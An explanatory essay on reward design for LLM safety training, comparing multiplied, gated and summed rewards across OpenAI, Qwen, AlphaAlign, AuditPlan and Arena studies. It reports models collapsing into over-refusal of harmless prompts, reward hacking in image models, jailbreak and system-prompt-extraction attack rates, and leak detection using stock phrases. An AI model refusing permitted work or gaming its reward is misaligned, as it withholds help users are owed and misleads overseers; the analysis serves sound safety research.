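If the scores are added, an extra point of helpfulness raises the reward by the same amount whether or not the answer is safe. If they are multiplied, the safety score scales that increase, since $\partial r/\partial h=s$. The table shows how much reward an answer gains when its helpfulness rises from 0.6 to 0.9.

| Safety score | Reward at $h=0.6$ | Reward at $h=0.9$ | Gain |
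|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A clear violation earns nothing, however useful it is, and the model gains nothing by making it more useful. This is a true veto.

When the scores are multiplied, an answer that mildly violates the safety rules can still score higher than a perfectly safe one if it is helpful enough. An answer with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.7 scores 0.63, while a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness of 0.6 scores 0.60. Yuan and colleagues, however, describe their aim as being as helpful as possible while strictly keeping to the safety rules.

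How many violations the multiplied score lets through depends on the best safe answer available. A violation with helpfulness $h'$ beats a fully safe answer with helpfulness $h$ whenever its safety score is above $h/h'$. If the only safe option is a curt refusal with helpfulness 0.1, a violation with helpfulness 0.9 wins with a safety score of 0.12. If the model can instead decline and offer alternatives, in a response with helpfulness 0.5, the same violation needs a safety score of at least 0.56. Giving credit for indirect help therefore makes the veto stricter, because it raises the reward that an unsafe answer has to beat.

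This is also why the supervised stage matters. It teaches the model to write partial answers and useful refusals, so they are likely to appear among the samples when reinforcement learning starts. Without them, a veto can push the model towards plain refusals, as the three-answer example showed.

Multiplying the scores leaves no weights to fit, but the reward now depends on the safety score being scaled correctly. If the safety model gives 0.7 to answers that deserve 0.3, the reward will favour many of them over safer ones. Rule-Based Rewards at least fits its weights to correctly ranked examples. Yuan and colleagues describe what the ends and the middle of the safety scale mean, but report no comparable test of whether the multiplied scores rank answers correctly.

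### The controlled comparison

To compare safe completions with refusal training, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping the architecture, the amount of safety training and the rest of the training data the same. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, two-thirds of which concerned illicit behaviour, and sampled four answers to each.

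A grader model rated the safe-completion version safer on dual-use prompts (those that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose) and about equally safe on harmless and malicious ones. On a scale from 1 to 4, its helpfulness score rose slightly on harmless and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. Replacing a flat refusal with an answer that only educates the user about safety adds one point. The model should mostly refuse malicious requests, so much of the gain there probably comes from more informative refusals, which the reward directly encourages.

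Illicit requests with malicious intent were the exception on safety, where the safe-completion version did slightly worse than the refusal-trained one. Yuan and colleagues mention this in a footnote and argue that the extra failures are probably mild. Their severity ratings support this, since harm shifted towards the lower levels whether they counted only unsafe answers or all answers. Still, a plain refusal is most often right in this category, and the multiplied score rewards the model for attempting more than that.

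The helpfulness averages cover only safe answers. The human evaluation is a useful check on them because its reviewers chose the more helpful of two answers whether or not either was safe. Three to five people reviewed each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, using their own judgement without seeing OpenAI's safety rules.

| Human judgement | Refusal training | Safe completions |
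|---|---|---|
| Share of answers rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Share of wins on helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.53 |

The remaining 17% of helpfulness comparisons were ties. If each tie counts as half a win, safe completions won about 61% of the time. The safety difference is small but probably real. The share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe, the lowest category, fell by a third. Reviewers also favoured the safe-completion model on the overall balance between helping and avoiding harm.

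This is good evidence that the new method beats the old one, but weak evidence about the effect of multiplying the scores, because the experiment replaced all of refusal training. The safe-completion model learned from different example answers and was rewarded for indirect help. It may also have trained under different safety rules, since the paper does not make clear whether the refusal-trained model used the rewritten ones. Any of these changes could have produced much of the gain. In Mu and colleagues' experiments, example answers alone accounted for about half of the improvement in safety.

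Yuan and colleagues do not report a run that changes only how the two scores combine. They also do not test multiplied scores without indirect helpfulness, a comparison that would show how much of the gain comes from rewarding better refusals.

### GPT-5 Thinking against o3

The comparison of released models shows the same pattern, with larger differences. A grader model rated GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones. Human reviewers rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 85% for o3. They found its answer more helpful in 56% of pairs and o3's more helpful in 32%. But GPT-5 Thinking was also a newer and more capable model with different training data, so safe completions account for only part of the improvement.

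Yuan and colleagues ran a separate test on 620 prompts related to biological risks, including some that only looked dangerous. Among o3's unsafe answers, 42.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm. For GPT-5 Thinking, the share was 14.7% (11.0% moderate and 3.7% high).

GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers overall on these prompts, so its lower share of severe failures did not come from adding mild ones. The number of severe failures must have fallen by more than the two percentages suggest. In the controlled pair, where the models differed only in safety training, safety on the biology prompts was about equal and helpfulness rose by roughly half a point. The remaining unsafe answers again shifted towards lower levels of harm.

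One would expect multiplying the scores to make failures milder. A severe violation earns zero and a borderline one keeps part of its reward, so when the model breaks the rules, it earns more if the violation is minor. A hard gate that gives every unsafe answer zero provides no such incentive.

### Safe completions in OpenAI's 2026 models

OpenAI has kept at least the name of the approach. In its GPT-5 system card, a safety report released with the model, OpenAI says that all GPT-5 models use safe completions. *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes the safety measures as largely unchanged.

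The term "safe completion" became more prominent during 2026. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) still reported its main content tests under "Disallowed Content". In September, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported the same kind of test under "Safe Completions", with a "safe completion rate" as the main measure. Two OpenAI documents from October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), keep that heading.

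The measure is narrower than its new name implies. An answer counts as a safe completion if neither its text nor the model's actions break the safety rules, so a flat refusal passes. The figure therefore doesn't show whether the model offered anything useful. OpenAI measures over-refusal separately.

Two changes are more substantial. First, the tests now cover agents, so OpenAI checks what the model does with its tools as well as what it writes. Second, the limit on what is acceptable can vary with the user. OpenAI trained Astra with a stricter limit for biology, which OpenAI can switch on in high-risk situations to limit its answers to more dual-use questions. With the stricter limit on, Astra scored 0.977 for safe completion. A similar setting for cybersecurity rules out most dual-use help for accounts that OpenAI considers risky.

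Astra's results under the standard biology rules show a familiar trade-off.

| Biology prompts | Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Safe | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use | Safe | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless | Not over-refused | 98.9% | 97.8% |

Unsafe answers to the severe prompts almost disappeared, but over-refusal doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI calls the increase a slight regression and says that, across its broader tests, Astra improved on both safety and helpfulness. In the same card, OpenAI reports a biology test by the nonprofit SecureBio in which over-refusal rose more. Astra with its safeguards refused 83% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%.

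The limits can block much legitimate cybersecurity work. Defenders write proof-of-concept exploits to confirm that a flaw is real, but under the standard safeguards Astra completed only 2.4% of tasks that required one. It completed 92% with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's setting for approved defenders, so the low score plainly came from the safeguards and not from a lack of ability. OpenAI's safeguards also include classifiers that run outside the model, so training doesn't account for the whole difference.

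The Astra card doesn't give a reward formula in its section on safe completions or its account of safety training, so it is unknown whether OpenAI still multiplies helpfulness by safety. OpenAI could have switched to a gate, a sum with large penalties or something else and kept the name "safe completions".

A model's trained-in caution can also be lost between versions. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers GPT-6 Astra's successor, which OpenAI released in November. With the outside classifiers turned off, an early variant rarely refused requests about evading biological screening, whereas GPT-6 Astra had refused in the same kind of test. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the complete system would not have revealed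 the lapse in the model.

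## Qwen3-4B-SafeRL trained with and without a helpfulness score

Yuan and colleagues never removed the helpfulness score from OpenAI's multiplied reward, so their experiments can't show what the safety score would have done alone. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, published by Alibaba's Qwen team in October 2025, compares training with and without a helpfulness score, though with a different veto. The team trained Qwen3-4B, a small chat model with 4 billion parameters, in two ways. One rewarded the model only for answers that a guard model labelled safe. The other, which produced Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, added a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusing.

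### Two rewards from one guard model

The guard model, Qwen3Guard, labels an answer safe, controversial or unsafe. "Controversial" covers content that only some applications would allow. The guard also labels refusals. Qwen3-4B can reason in writing before it answers, so the guard checks the reasoning as well as the answer.

The safety-only reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the guard labels both the reasoning and the answer safe}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

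A controversial answer earns 0. A plain refusal and a careful answer that helps the user as much as the safety rules allow both earn 1, so this reward gives the model no incentive to choose the more useful response.

The combined reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}\min(-10,\,h) & \text{if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe}\\ \min(-5,\,h) & \text{if the answer is a refusal}\\ h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

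Here $h$ is a helpfulness score from Qwen's preference model *WorldPM-72B-HelpSteer2*. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained such models on about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, using users' votes to decide which answer was better. According to its model card, the version used here had further training on about 7,000 comparisons from the human-annotated HelpSteer2 dataset.

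The table applies both rewards to the three answers to the pyrotechnics question, with invented values of $h$.

| Answer | $h$ | Safety-only reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, unsafe | 4 | 0 | −10 |
| Partial, safe | 2 | 1 | **2** |
| Refusal | −3 | 1 | −5 |

The cap of −10 vetoes any answer the guard flags as unsafe, since making the answer more useful cannot raise its reward above −10. Mild and severe violations both get −10, so this reward gives no credit for making a violation milder, whereas OpenAI's product of scores does.

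The safety-only formula tests whether an answer is "safe", while the combined formula tests whether it is "unsafe", and Qwen doesn't explain how the combined formula treats controversial answers. If the cap doesn't apply to them, the combined run also had a laxer veto.

### When the ranking fails

The caps are meant to rank safe answers first, refusals second and unsafe answers last. But a cap can only lower scores, so a refusal with $h=-12$ stays at −12 and ranks below an unsafe answer at −10. Similarly, a clumsy but safe answer with $h=-7$ ranks below a refusal at −5. The first failure is more worrying because a helpfulness model can be expected to score refusals low.

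How often this happens depends on where the scores of $h$ tend to fall, which the Bradley–Terry loss that Wang and colleagues use does not determine. Subtracting 10 from every value of $h$ in the table would change the combined rewards to −10 for the unsafe answer, −8 for the partial one and −13 for the refusal. Adding 10 would keep the intended order but make the penalty for the refusal much larger, because its reward would drop from 7 to −5 instead of from −3 to −5.

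Qwen gives no typical range for $h$ where it introduces the reward. It presumably chose −5 and −10 to suit the scores it saw. A safer formula would give every unsafe answer exactly −10, every refusal exactly −5, and every other answer $h$ with a floor of, say, −4. That would guarantee the ranking whatever the preference model's scale.

### Why penalise refusals of harmful requests?

All the training prompts came from WildJailbreak, a public dataset, and were requests for something harmful, made either directly or through a jailbreak. Under Mu and colleagues' rules, the right response to many of them would have been a refusal, but Qwen's reward penalizes refusals.

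Despite the penalty, the model can still learn to refuse when it finds no better safe answer, because the training algorithm only compares answers to the same prompt. Qwen used GSPO, which normalises rewards within each group of answers, as GRPO does (*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, 2026). After normalisation, the partial answer in the table above gets +1.29, the refusal −0.14 and the unsafe answer −1.15. If the group contains only the refusal and the unsafe answer, the refusal gets +1, so training reinforces it.

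The penalty does encourage the model to take more risks. Suppose the model attempts an answer with $h=2$, and the guard flags such attempts as unsafe with probability $p$. The attempt earns $2-12p$ on average, which beats the refusal's −5 as long as $p$ is below 58%. If refusals kept their raw score of −3, the limit would be 42%. Under the safety-only reward, an attempt earns $1-p$ on average, which never beats the 1 that a reliable refusal earns. Even a small chance of a flag then pushes the model towards refusing. (These sums leave out the rescaling within each group.)

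The guard also mislabels some answers as refusals. On WildGuardTest, a set of labelled conversations, the version of Qwen3Guard that supplied the reward found 98.4% of refusals, but only 83.3% of the answers it labelled as refusals were correctly labelled. Some of the mislabelled answers may decline one part of a request and help with another, which this reward should encourage.

### Prompts that Qwen left out

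Before training, Qwen generated eight answers to each prompt and dropped the prompt if the guard rated all eight safe or all eight unsafe. This left 13,700 examples for training with reasoning and 6,700 for training without it.

The filter avoids groups in which every answer earns the same reward, because the model learns nothing from them. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training reasoning models, handles the same problem by sampling until it has a full batch of prompts with mixed results.

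When all eight answers to a prompt are safe, the safety-only reward gives each a 1, so dropping the prompt loses nothing. Under the combined reward, each answer would usually have a different helpfulness score, and the model could have learned from the prompt which safe answer was the most useful.

Dropping the prompts with eight unsafe answers also has a drawback, since these probably include the most effective jailbreaks. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) similarly criticises DAPO's filter for discarding the hardest and easiest prompts and concentrating training on the middle. If a model answers a prompt safely 10% of the time, eight samples have a 43% chance of all being unsafe. *Reinforce-Ada* instead draws more samples for hard prompts, which makes a rare success more likely to appear.

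Qwen describes only one round of filtering, before training, so uniform groups could return as the model changed. A model that is safe 99.7% of the time gives eight safe answers in a row about 98% of the time. So once the safety-only model had learned to refuse, its reward provided almost no signal to stop refusing.

### Results without reasoning

Qwen tested the models on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak. It rated safety with both Qwen3-235B, a much larger Qwen chat model, and WildGuard, a guard model from outside the company. It also used WildGuard to count refusals. For general requests, Qwen used a separate test, Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge for the win rate.

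| Model, without reasoning | Safe by Qwen3-235B | Safe by WildGuard | Refusals | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Safety-only reward | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Combined reward | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% | 10.7% |

The model trained only for safety became almost perfectly safe by refusing almost everything in the test. The model trained for both safety and helpfulness became much safer than the original and refused less often.

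If the safety and refusal rates cover the same prompts, at least 35% of the original model's answers were safe without being refusals, even by the stricter judge. Training could therefore reward safe answers of a kind the model already gave. A model that could only comply fully or refuse would have had far less to learn from.

Nine in ten test prompts were harmful, so the refusal column does not measure over-refusal. If it covers all 2,210 prompts, the safety-only model refused about 2,135 of them, including at least 135 harmless ones, or 64% of the harmless prompts. The combined model refused about 117 prompts, but Qwen does not report how many were harmless. Its 5.3% refusal rate could be a good result, depending on whether its other answers to harmful requests redirect the user or leave out the dangerous part, which is for the safety judges to determine.

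The safety-only model lost only one point on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark. On AIME25, a mathematics competition, it scored 19.5%, against 19.1% for the original model. Its collapse into refusal therefore mostly affected prompts like those it had trained on, and a developer who looked only at general benchmarks could easily have missed it.

### Results with reasoning

| Model, with reasoning | Safe by Qwen3-235B | Safe by WildGuard | Refusals | Arena-Hard | GPQA |
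|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43.8% | 59.0% | 6.5% | 13.7% | 55.9% |
| Safety-only reward | 99.7% | 100.0% | 95.2% | 11.7% | 53.1% |
| Combined reward | 83.4% | 97.4% | 6.2% | 16.6% | 51.2% |

Safety and refusals follow the same pattern, and the combined model's gain on Arena-Hard is larger. But with reasoning, the combined model lost 4.7 points on GPQA (a test of difficult science questions), 2.1 on AIME25 and 0.9 on a coding benchmark. Without reasoning, its GPQA score fell by only 0.9 points. Qwen's conclusion that the combined reward preserves general ability therefore seems too generous.

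These losses could partly be noise. If Qwen used the common 198-question version of GPQA, 4.7 points is about nine questions, and a single run would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. The safety-only model also lost 2.8 points, so the helpfulness score can't be the only cause. Training only on harmful prompts, with a veto on the reasoning, may also weaken reasoning on other subjects.

Under that veto, a model that works through a harmful method in its reasoning and then refuses gets a combined reward of at most −10, the same limit as if it had given the user the method. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) instead uses one reward to encourage the model to explore harmful lines of reasoning when this is useful, and another to encourage a safe final answer. The resulting model, SEAR-1.5B, had the lowest over-refusal of a wide range of models and remained safe.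 The two methods have not been compared directly, but this result is a reason to doubt that unsafe reasoning should always be penalized as heavily as an unsafe answer.

### How much safety did the combined reward cost?

Moving from the safety-only reward to the combined one lowered safety compliance by 13.2 points without reasoning and 16.3 points with it as judged by Qwen3-235B, but by only 1.9 and 2.6 points as judged by WildGuard. By WildGuard's ratings, the safety loss looks small for the helpfulness gained. But with the combined reward, Qwen3-235B rated roughly one answer in seven unsafe without reasoning, and one in six with it.

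The judges hardly disagree about the safety-only model because a refusal is easy to recognise as safe. The combined reward pushes the model towards answers that engage with a harmful request but leave something out, which are harder to judge. When this model answers without reasoning, at least 11.6% of its answers must have been rated unsafe by Qwen3-235B but safe by WildGuard.

Neither judge is clearly the one to trust. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, WildGuard averaged an F1 score of 79.9 on seven English sets of labelled answers, below the 83.7 of the guard used in training, so the 98.1% safety rate based on its judgments should be read with some caution. WildGuard is also a guard model, so it may well miss the same unsafe answers as Qwen3Guard. Qwen3-235B is a general chat model, but it comes from the family of models that supplied preliminary labels for Qwen3Guard's training data.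 It was still the harsher of the two judges, although one would expect this connection to make it agree with the guard more.

If controversial answers escaped the cap in the combined run, that could explain part of the gap, since a strict judge might call many of them unsafe. Human ratings of a sample of the disputed answers would help settle this, but Qwen reports none. Qwen summarizes the combined model's improvement using WildGuard's figures, which rise from about 60% to over 97%.

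### The run that Qwen did not report

Qwen used the guard model in both runs and changed the rest of the reward. The experiment therefore shows the effect of the helpfulness part of the reward. Without it, the model refused almost everything in the safety test. To measure the effect of the veto, Qwen would have needed a third run with the preference score alone and no cap on unsafe answers.

A preference model may itself give dangerous answers low scores. If so, training on its scores without a veto would have produced some of the rise in safety compliance from 47.5% to 86.5%, but we can't tell how much from the two published runs.

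The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the preference score from that of the refusal penalty, because the combined reward introduced both at once. The penalty alone might have prevented the collapse, since any safe answer would then score higher than a refusal. But the model could have satisfied that reward with harmless but useless text, which the preference score discourages.

### Boundary Guidance and the smallest model

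A run with only a preference score does exist in a related experiment. In *Don't Walk the Line*, Sarah Ball and Andreas Haupt trained models to work behind a filter that blocks unsafe answers. Their method, Boundary Guidance, uses the reward

$$R=u+|t-0.5|$$

where $u$ is a reward model's score and $t$ is the guard model's probability that the answer is unsafe. The guard term rewards answers that the filter can classify with confidence. A clearly unsafe answer earns as much from it as a clearly safe one, because the filter should block it. This is a sum with no veto in training. The filter supplies the veto after the model has written its answer.

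Ball and Haupt trained four models with this reward, with the guard term alone, and with the reward model alone. Each cell gives GPT-4.1's ratings after filtering, first for helpfulness (1 to 4) and then for harmfulness (0 to 3). A blocked answer counts as harmless and useless.

| Model | Before training | Guard only | Reward model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.13 / 0.27 | 1.40 / 0.01 | 2.38 / 0.15 | 2.26 / 0.17 |
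| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.72 / 0.19 | 2.75 / 0.03 | 2.76 / 0.03 | 2.75 / 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.63 / 0.07 | 2.67 / 0.01 | 2.65 / 0.11 | 2.66 / 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.77 / 0.14 | 2.80 / 0.05 | 2.79 / 0.05 | 2.71 / 0.03 |

For the two larger Qwen models, the reward model alone lowered harmfulness as much as the guard did. That column shows that the guard can't be credited with the whole improvement. The pattern didn't hold for Gemma, whose answers became slightly more harmful with the reward model alone and safer with the guard. The scores describe each model and its filter together, so they don't show how safe each model would be on its own.

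When trained with the guard term alone, the smallest model collapsed into refusal, and its helpfulness on harmless prompts fell from 3.14 to 1.24. Ball and Haupt suspect that such a small model lacks the capacity to learn anything subtler. The larger models kept answering harmless prompts even though the guard term contains no penalty for refusing. One likely reason is that 3,000 of the 7,880 training prompts were ordinary requests. The guard was already confident that the answers to these were safe, so refusing would have added little to the reward. Qwen's training set had no such prompts.

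Helpfulness depends on the guard as well as the model's size. With a 2-billion-parameter guard in place of the 8-billion-parameter one, Ball and Haupt's 7-billion-parameter model fell in helpfulness from 2.99 to 2.10. With a guard of only 125 million parameters, it fell from 3.02 to 2.71. The starting scores differ because each filter blocks different answers. Harmfulness dropped sharply in both cases, so both guards would have passed a test of safety alone. Mu and colleagues found the same when they used a smaller grader.

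The good results for larger models also depend on which model judges helpfulness. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, guard-only training lowered helpfulness by 0.24 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.20 for Gemma, and raised it by 0.15 for the largest model. Ball and Haupt report one training run per setting, so small differences in the table deserve little weight. The combined column may also be poor evidence about balancing the two signals, because the guard term can add at most half a point, while the reward model's score has no fixed range and Ball and Haupt did not rescale it.

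### AlphaAlign rewards refusals according to the prompt

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also trained models with and without a helpfulness reward in *AlphaAlign*, but their safety reward already penalises over-refusal. Each training prompt is labelled harmful or harmless. Refusing a harmful prompt earns a bonus, and refusing a harmless one incurs an equal penalty. A list of stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", determines what counts as a refusal. The model also earns a reward for writing its safety reasoning and its answer in the required format.

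On harmless prompts, the model can earn a helpfulness reward too. A reward model scores a group of answers, and each answer that isn't a refusal receives

$$R_h=\max\left(\frac{h-\text{mean}(h)}{\text{std}(h)},\,0\right)$$

An above-average answer gets a positive score, and a below-average one gets zero. Zhang and colleagues avoid negative scores here so that a mediocre answer to a harmless question doesn't look like a safety failure.

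AlphaAlign first trained an untuned 3-billion-parameter model on the safety reward alone. The model became much safer, and over-refusal kept falling during training, the opposite of what happened to Qwen's safety-only model. Qwen's safety-only training used only harmful prompts and rewarded refusals and safe answers equally, whereas AlphaAlign's included about as many harmless prompts as harmful ones and penalized the model for refusing the harmless ones. A helpfulness score is therefore not the only way to prevent a collapse into over-refusal.

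The helpfulness score did improve the quality of the answers. When Zhang and colleagues removed it from the full method, general ability suffered, and they report that keeping it did not compromise safety. This fits the formula. On harmless prompts, the safety reward depends only on whether the model refuses, so a poor answer scores as well as a good one.

The full method reduced jailbreaks in two Qwen2.5 chat models, but its effects on helpfulness were mixed. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the success rate of jailbreaks from WildGuardTest fell from 31.6% to 6.4%, and over-refusal on a set of harmless contrast prompts fell from 11.1% to 8.7%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, jailbreak success fell from 27.1% to 0.3%, but over-refusal rose from 3.7% to 6.9%. Both Qwen models improved on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, but a 3-billion-parameter Llama model lost 8.3 points.

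The drawback of AlphaAlign's simplicity is how it treats harmful prompts. If the pyrotechnics question is labelled "harmful", a partial, safe answer earns no bonus, and neither do the full instructions. Qwen's combined reward can differ between those two answers because it depends on the answer's content. But it also penalises a refusal even when there is no safe help to offer.

Several designs from 2026 lower the reward for refusing only where an answer is appropriate. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) also uses a Qwen guard model, but it gives any safe response to a harmful prompt, including a refusal, the full safety score of 1.5. On prompts that are merely sensitive, a safe response scores 0.5, plus another 1.0 if it answers the question. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* applies its refusal penalty only to harmless examples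 mixed into the training data. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains on a separate set of harmless prompts that look harmful. It rewards the model for reasoning that such a prompt is harmless, for acting on that conclusion, and for giving a correct and useful answer.

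## Gate against weighted sum in AuditPlan and Arena's image models

Neither OpenAI nor Qwen published a run that replaced the veto with a weighted sum. Two groups did this in autumn 2026, one with a small chat model and the other with an image generator. The chat model's gate depends on whether the model understood the request, and the image generator's gate checks for garbled lettering and the wrong visual style, so neither is quite equivalent to a safety veto.

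### AuditPlan's gate, case by case

In *AUDITPLAN*, Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal (2026) train a model to write a short plan before it answers. The plan labels the request as harmless, a jailbreak or an attempt to extract hidden instructions, and commits the model to answering, refusing or deflecting. The user sees only the answer, and the developer keeps the plan in a log.

A model that refuses anything suspicious can look safe without having recognised a single threat. The gate is meant to stop such refusals from paying well. It gives each output a base reward:

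| Plan | Answer | Base reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Safe | +2 |
| Wrong | Safe | −0.5 |
| Correct | Unsafe | −2 |
| Malformed | Any | 0 |
| Wrong | Unsafe | 0 |

Suppose a user claims to be a compliance officer and asks for weapon instructions. If the model's plan labels the request a jailbreak and the model refuses, it gets 2 points. If the plan labels the request harmless and the model still refuses, it loses half a point, even though the user sees the same refusal. The model gets the heaviest penalty if its plan labels the request a jailbreak and commits to refusing, but it then gives the instructions. If the software can't parse the plan, the model gets no points, whatever its response.

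In the last row, a model that has mistaken an attack for a harmless request gets a higher base reward for complying (0) than for refusing (−0.5). Jampani and colleagues say they chose the constants to rank a safe answer with a wrong plan above a malformed output and to put unsafe behaviour last, but the values in the table don't produce that order.

The rest of the reward may repair it. The full formula is

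$$R_{\text{gate}} = g + \lambda_1 R_{\text{safe}} + \lambda_2 R_{\text{leak}} + \lambda_3 R_{\text{plan}} + \lambda_4 R_{\text{util}} + \lambda_5 R_{\text{format}}$$

where $g$ is the base reward and the other terms score safety, leakage of hidden text, the plan, usefulness and formatting, each from 0 to 1. After a wrong plan, refusing the attack beats complying with it if these terms favour the refusal by more than half a point. Whether they do depends on the weights, which the published list of training settings leaves out.

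The weighted sum in the comparison uses the same five scores without $g$, so the "gate" is a sum with one large extra term, whose value depends on the plan and the answer together. The usefulness score rewards help only with harmless requests, so even the plain sum has no term that rewards a helpful answer to a harmful request. The plain sum does let a safe-looking refusal make up for a wrong plan.

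### What the gate changed in a 3-billion-parameter model

Jampani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with each reward, keeping the starting point, data and detectors the same. They tested each version on 300 harmful prompts, 300 attempts to extract hidden text and 300 ordinary chat prompts.

| Training | Successful attacks | Leaks | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 26.7% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
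| Answer without a plan | 20.5% | 0.9% | 15.6% |
| Free-form explanation, then answer | 18.9% | 0.88% | 9.8% |
| Plan with weighted sum | 24.0% | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| Plan with gate | 11.6% | 0.36% | 2.0% |

Replacing the weighted sum with the gate cut successful attacks by 51.9%, leaks by 64.3% (64.0% in the main text) and over-refusals by 82.1%. On 300 prompts of each kind, successful attacks fell from roughly 72 to 35 and over-refusals from about 33 to six. Leaks fell from about three to one, so their large percentage drop reflects a difference of only two prompts.

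The weighted sum was also a weak baseline. It hardly improved on supervised training, and the model that wrote a free-form explanation beat it on all three measures. The gate's reduction in over-refusal holds up better against that stronger model than its reduction in successful attacks. The first is still 80%, while the second shrinks to 39%.

The gate's figures are averages over three random seeds, while the weighted sum has a single figure with no measure of spread. The significance tests treat that figure as exact, so they don't account for random variation in the weighted sum's training.

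With the gate, the model labelled the threat correctly in its plan 72% of the time, up from 58% with the weighted sum, but about one plan in six was still malformed. If the label accuracy covers the same 900 prompts, the label was wrong or unreadable for 28% of them, yet the model behaved badly on only about 5%. Some of these errors are harmless, since a jailbreak mislabelled as an extraction attempt calls for a refusal either way. But the model evidently still often gave an acceptable answer after a wrong plan, a combination the gate penalises.

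Helpfulness is measured only by over-refusal, so a dull or mistaken answer to a harmless question counts the same as a good one. The 300 harmless prompts were also ordinary conversation. A further test on 180 prompts included harmless security questions, and the gate still outperformed the weighted sum there. Runs with 4 and 7 billion parameters did better still, but Jampani and colleagues list no weighted-sum run at those sizes.

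### The judge and the size of the gate

To find leaks, the system first searches for planted secret strings and stock phrases such as "my system prompt". A language model then judges whether the answer paraphrases hidden text. A similar judge helps monitor harmful content. Jampani and colleagues kept the judge's prompts and thresholds fixed across training and testing, and they warn that attack and leakage rates could change with another judge. They leave human review and a proper comparison of judges to future work. In a small check of 150 answers, agreement with a second audit was 0.86 and the ranking of models was the same.

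Using the same judge for training and testing can make a model look better than it is. The model trained on the weighted sum could have benefited too, so the shared judge probably distorts the absolute rates more than the comparison between the models.

Another test varied the gate's three constants. Halving them all, to +1, −0.25 and −1, raised the attack success rate to 24.6%, slightly worse than the plain sum, and over-refusal to 6.8%. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so halving the *whole* reward would have had no effect. Halving only the constants made the gate smaller relative to the five added scores. The gate seems to work when it is large enough to outweigh the sum of those scores, as a large penalty would. Each setting had only one run, so luck may have contributed, and the other four alternatives all kept attack success between 11.8% and 12.9%.

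### Arena's veto on reward hacking

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses a veto against reward hacking. The veto doesn't check for harm, so a dangerous or offensive image would pass if its lettering and style were right. The work comes from Arena, which runs a public leaderboard where people compare the outputs of two models without knowing which model produced each.

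The main experiments train FLUX.2-dev, an open image model, on three scores. The first is a preference model's estimate of how much people will like an image, based on training with about 5 million votes from the leaderboard. The second is a checklist of whether the image contains what the prompt specifies. The third penalises unrequested additions, but only if the prompt requires strict adherence. For example, some flowers would be acceptable in an image of a country road in an Impressionist style.

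The first model trained this way clearly beat the base model, but an audit of 205 of its failures found two recurring faults. It added garbled writing to objects, such as a napkin, and it drifted towards photographic realism when the prompt asked for an illustration. Ban and colleagues wrote a detector for each fault and trained a second model with this rule:

$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

Here $z$ is the preference score, rescaled so that its batch average is zero, and $v$ is 1 if a relevant detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. The score of an attractive image with garbled writing drops to zero, while an unattractive one with the same fault keeps its negative score. Clean images get no bonus. The other two scores are added afterwards, so a faulty image can still earn reward for containing the right objects.

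The alternative was to add a score for passing the checks. The table compares the two methods on four invented images, with a bonus of 1 point for passing and the other scores left out.

| Image | Preference score | With bonus | With veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive, clean | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Attractive, garbled writing | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Dull, clean | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Dull, garbled writing | −1.4 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
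| Average | 0.0 | 0.5 | −0.35 |

Both methods rank the attractive, clean image first, but they treat dull images differently. With the bonus, a dull image gains a full point by passing the check, so the model can raise its reward without making images people like more. For example, it could leave out all writing, since an image with no text contains no garbled text. With the veto, passing the check adds nothing to a dull image's reward, and an image must be both attractive and clean to earn a high preference reward.

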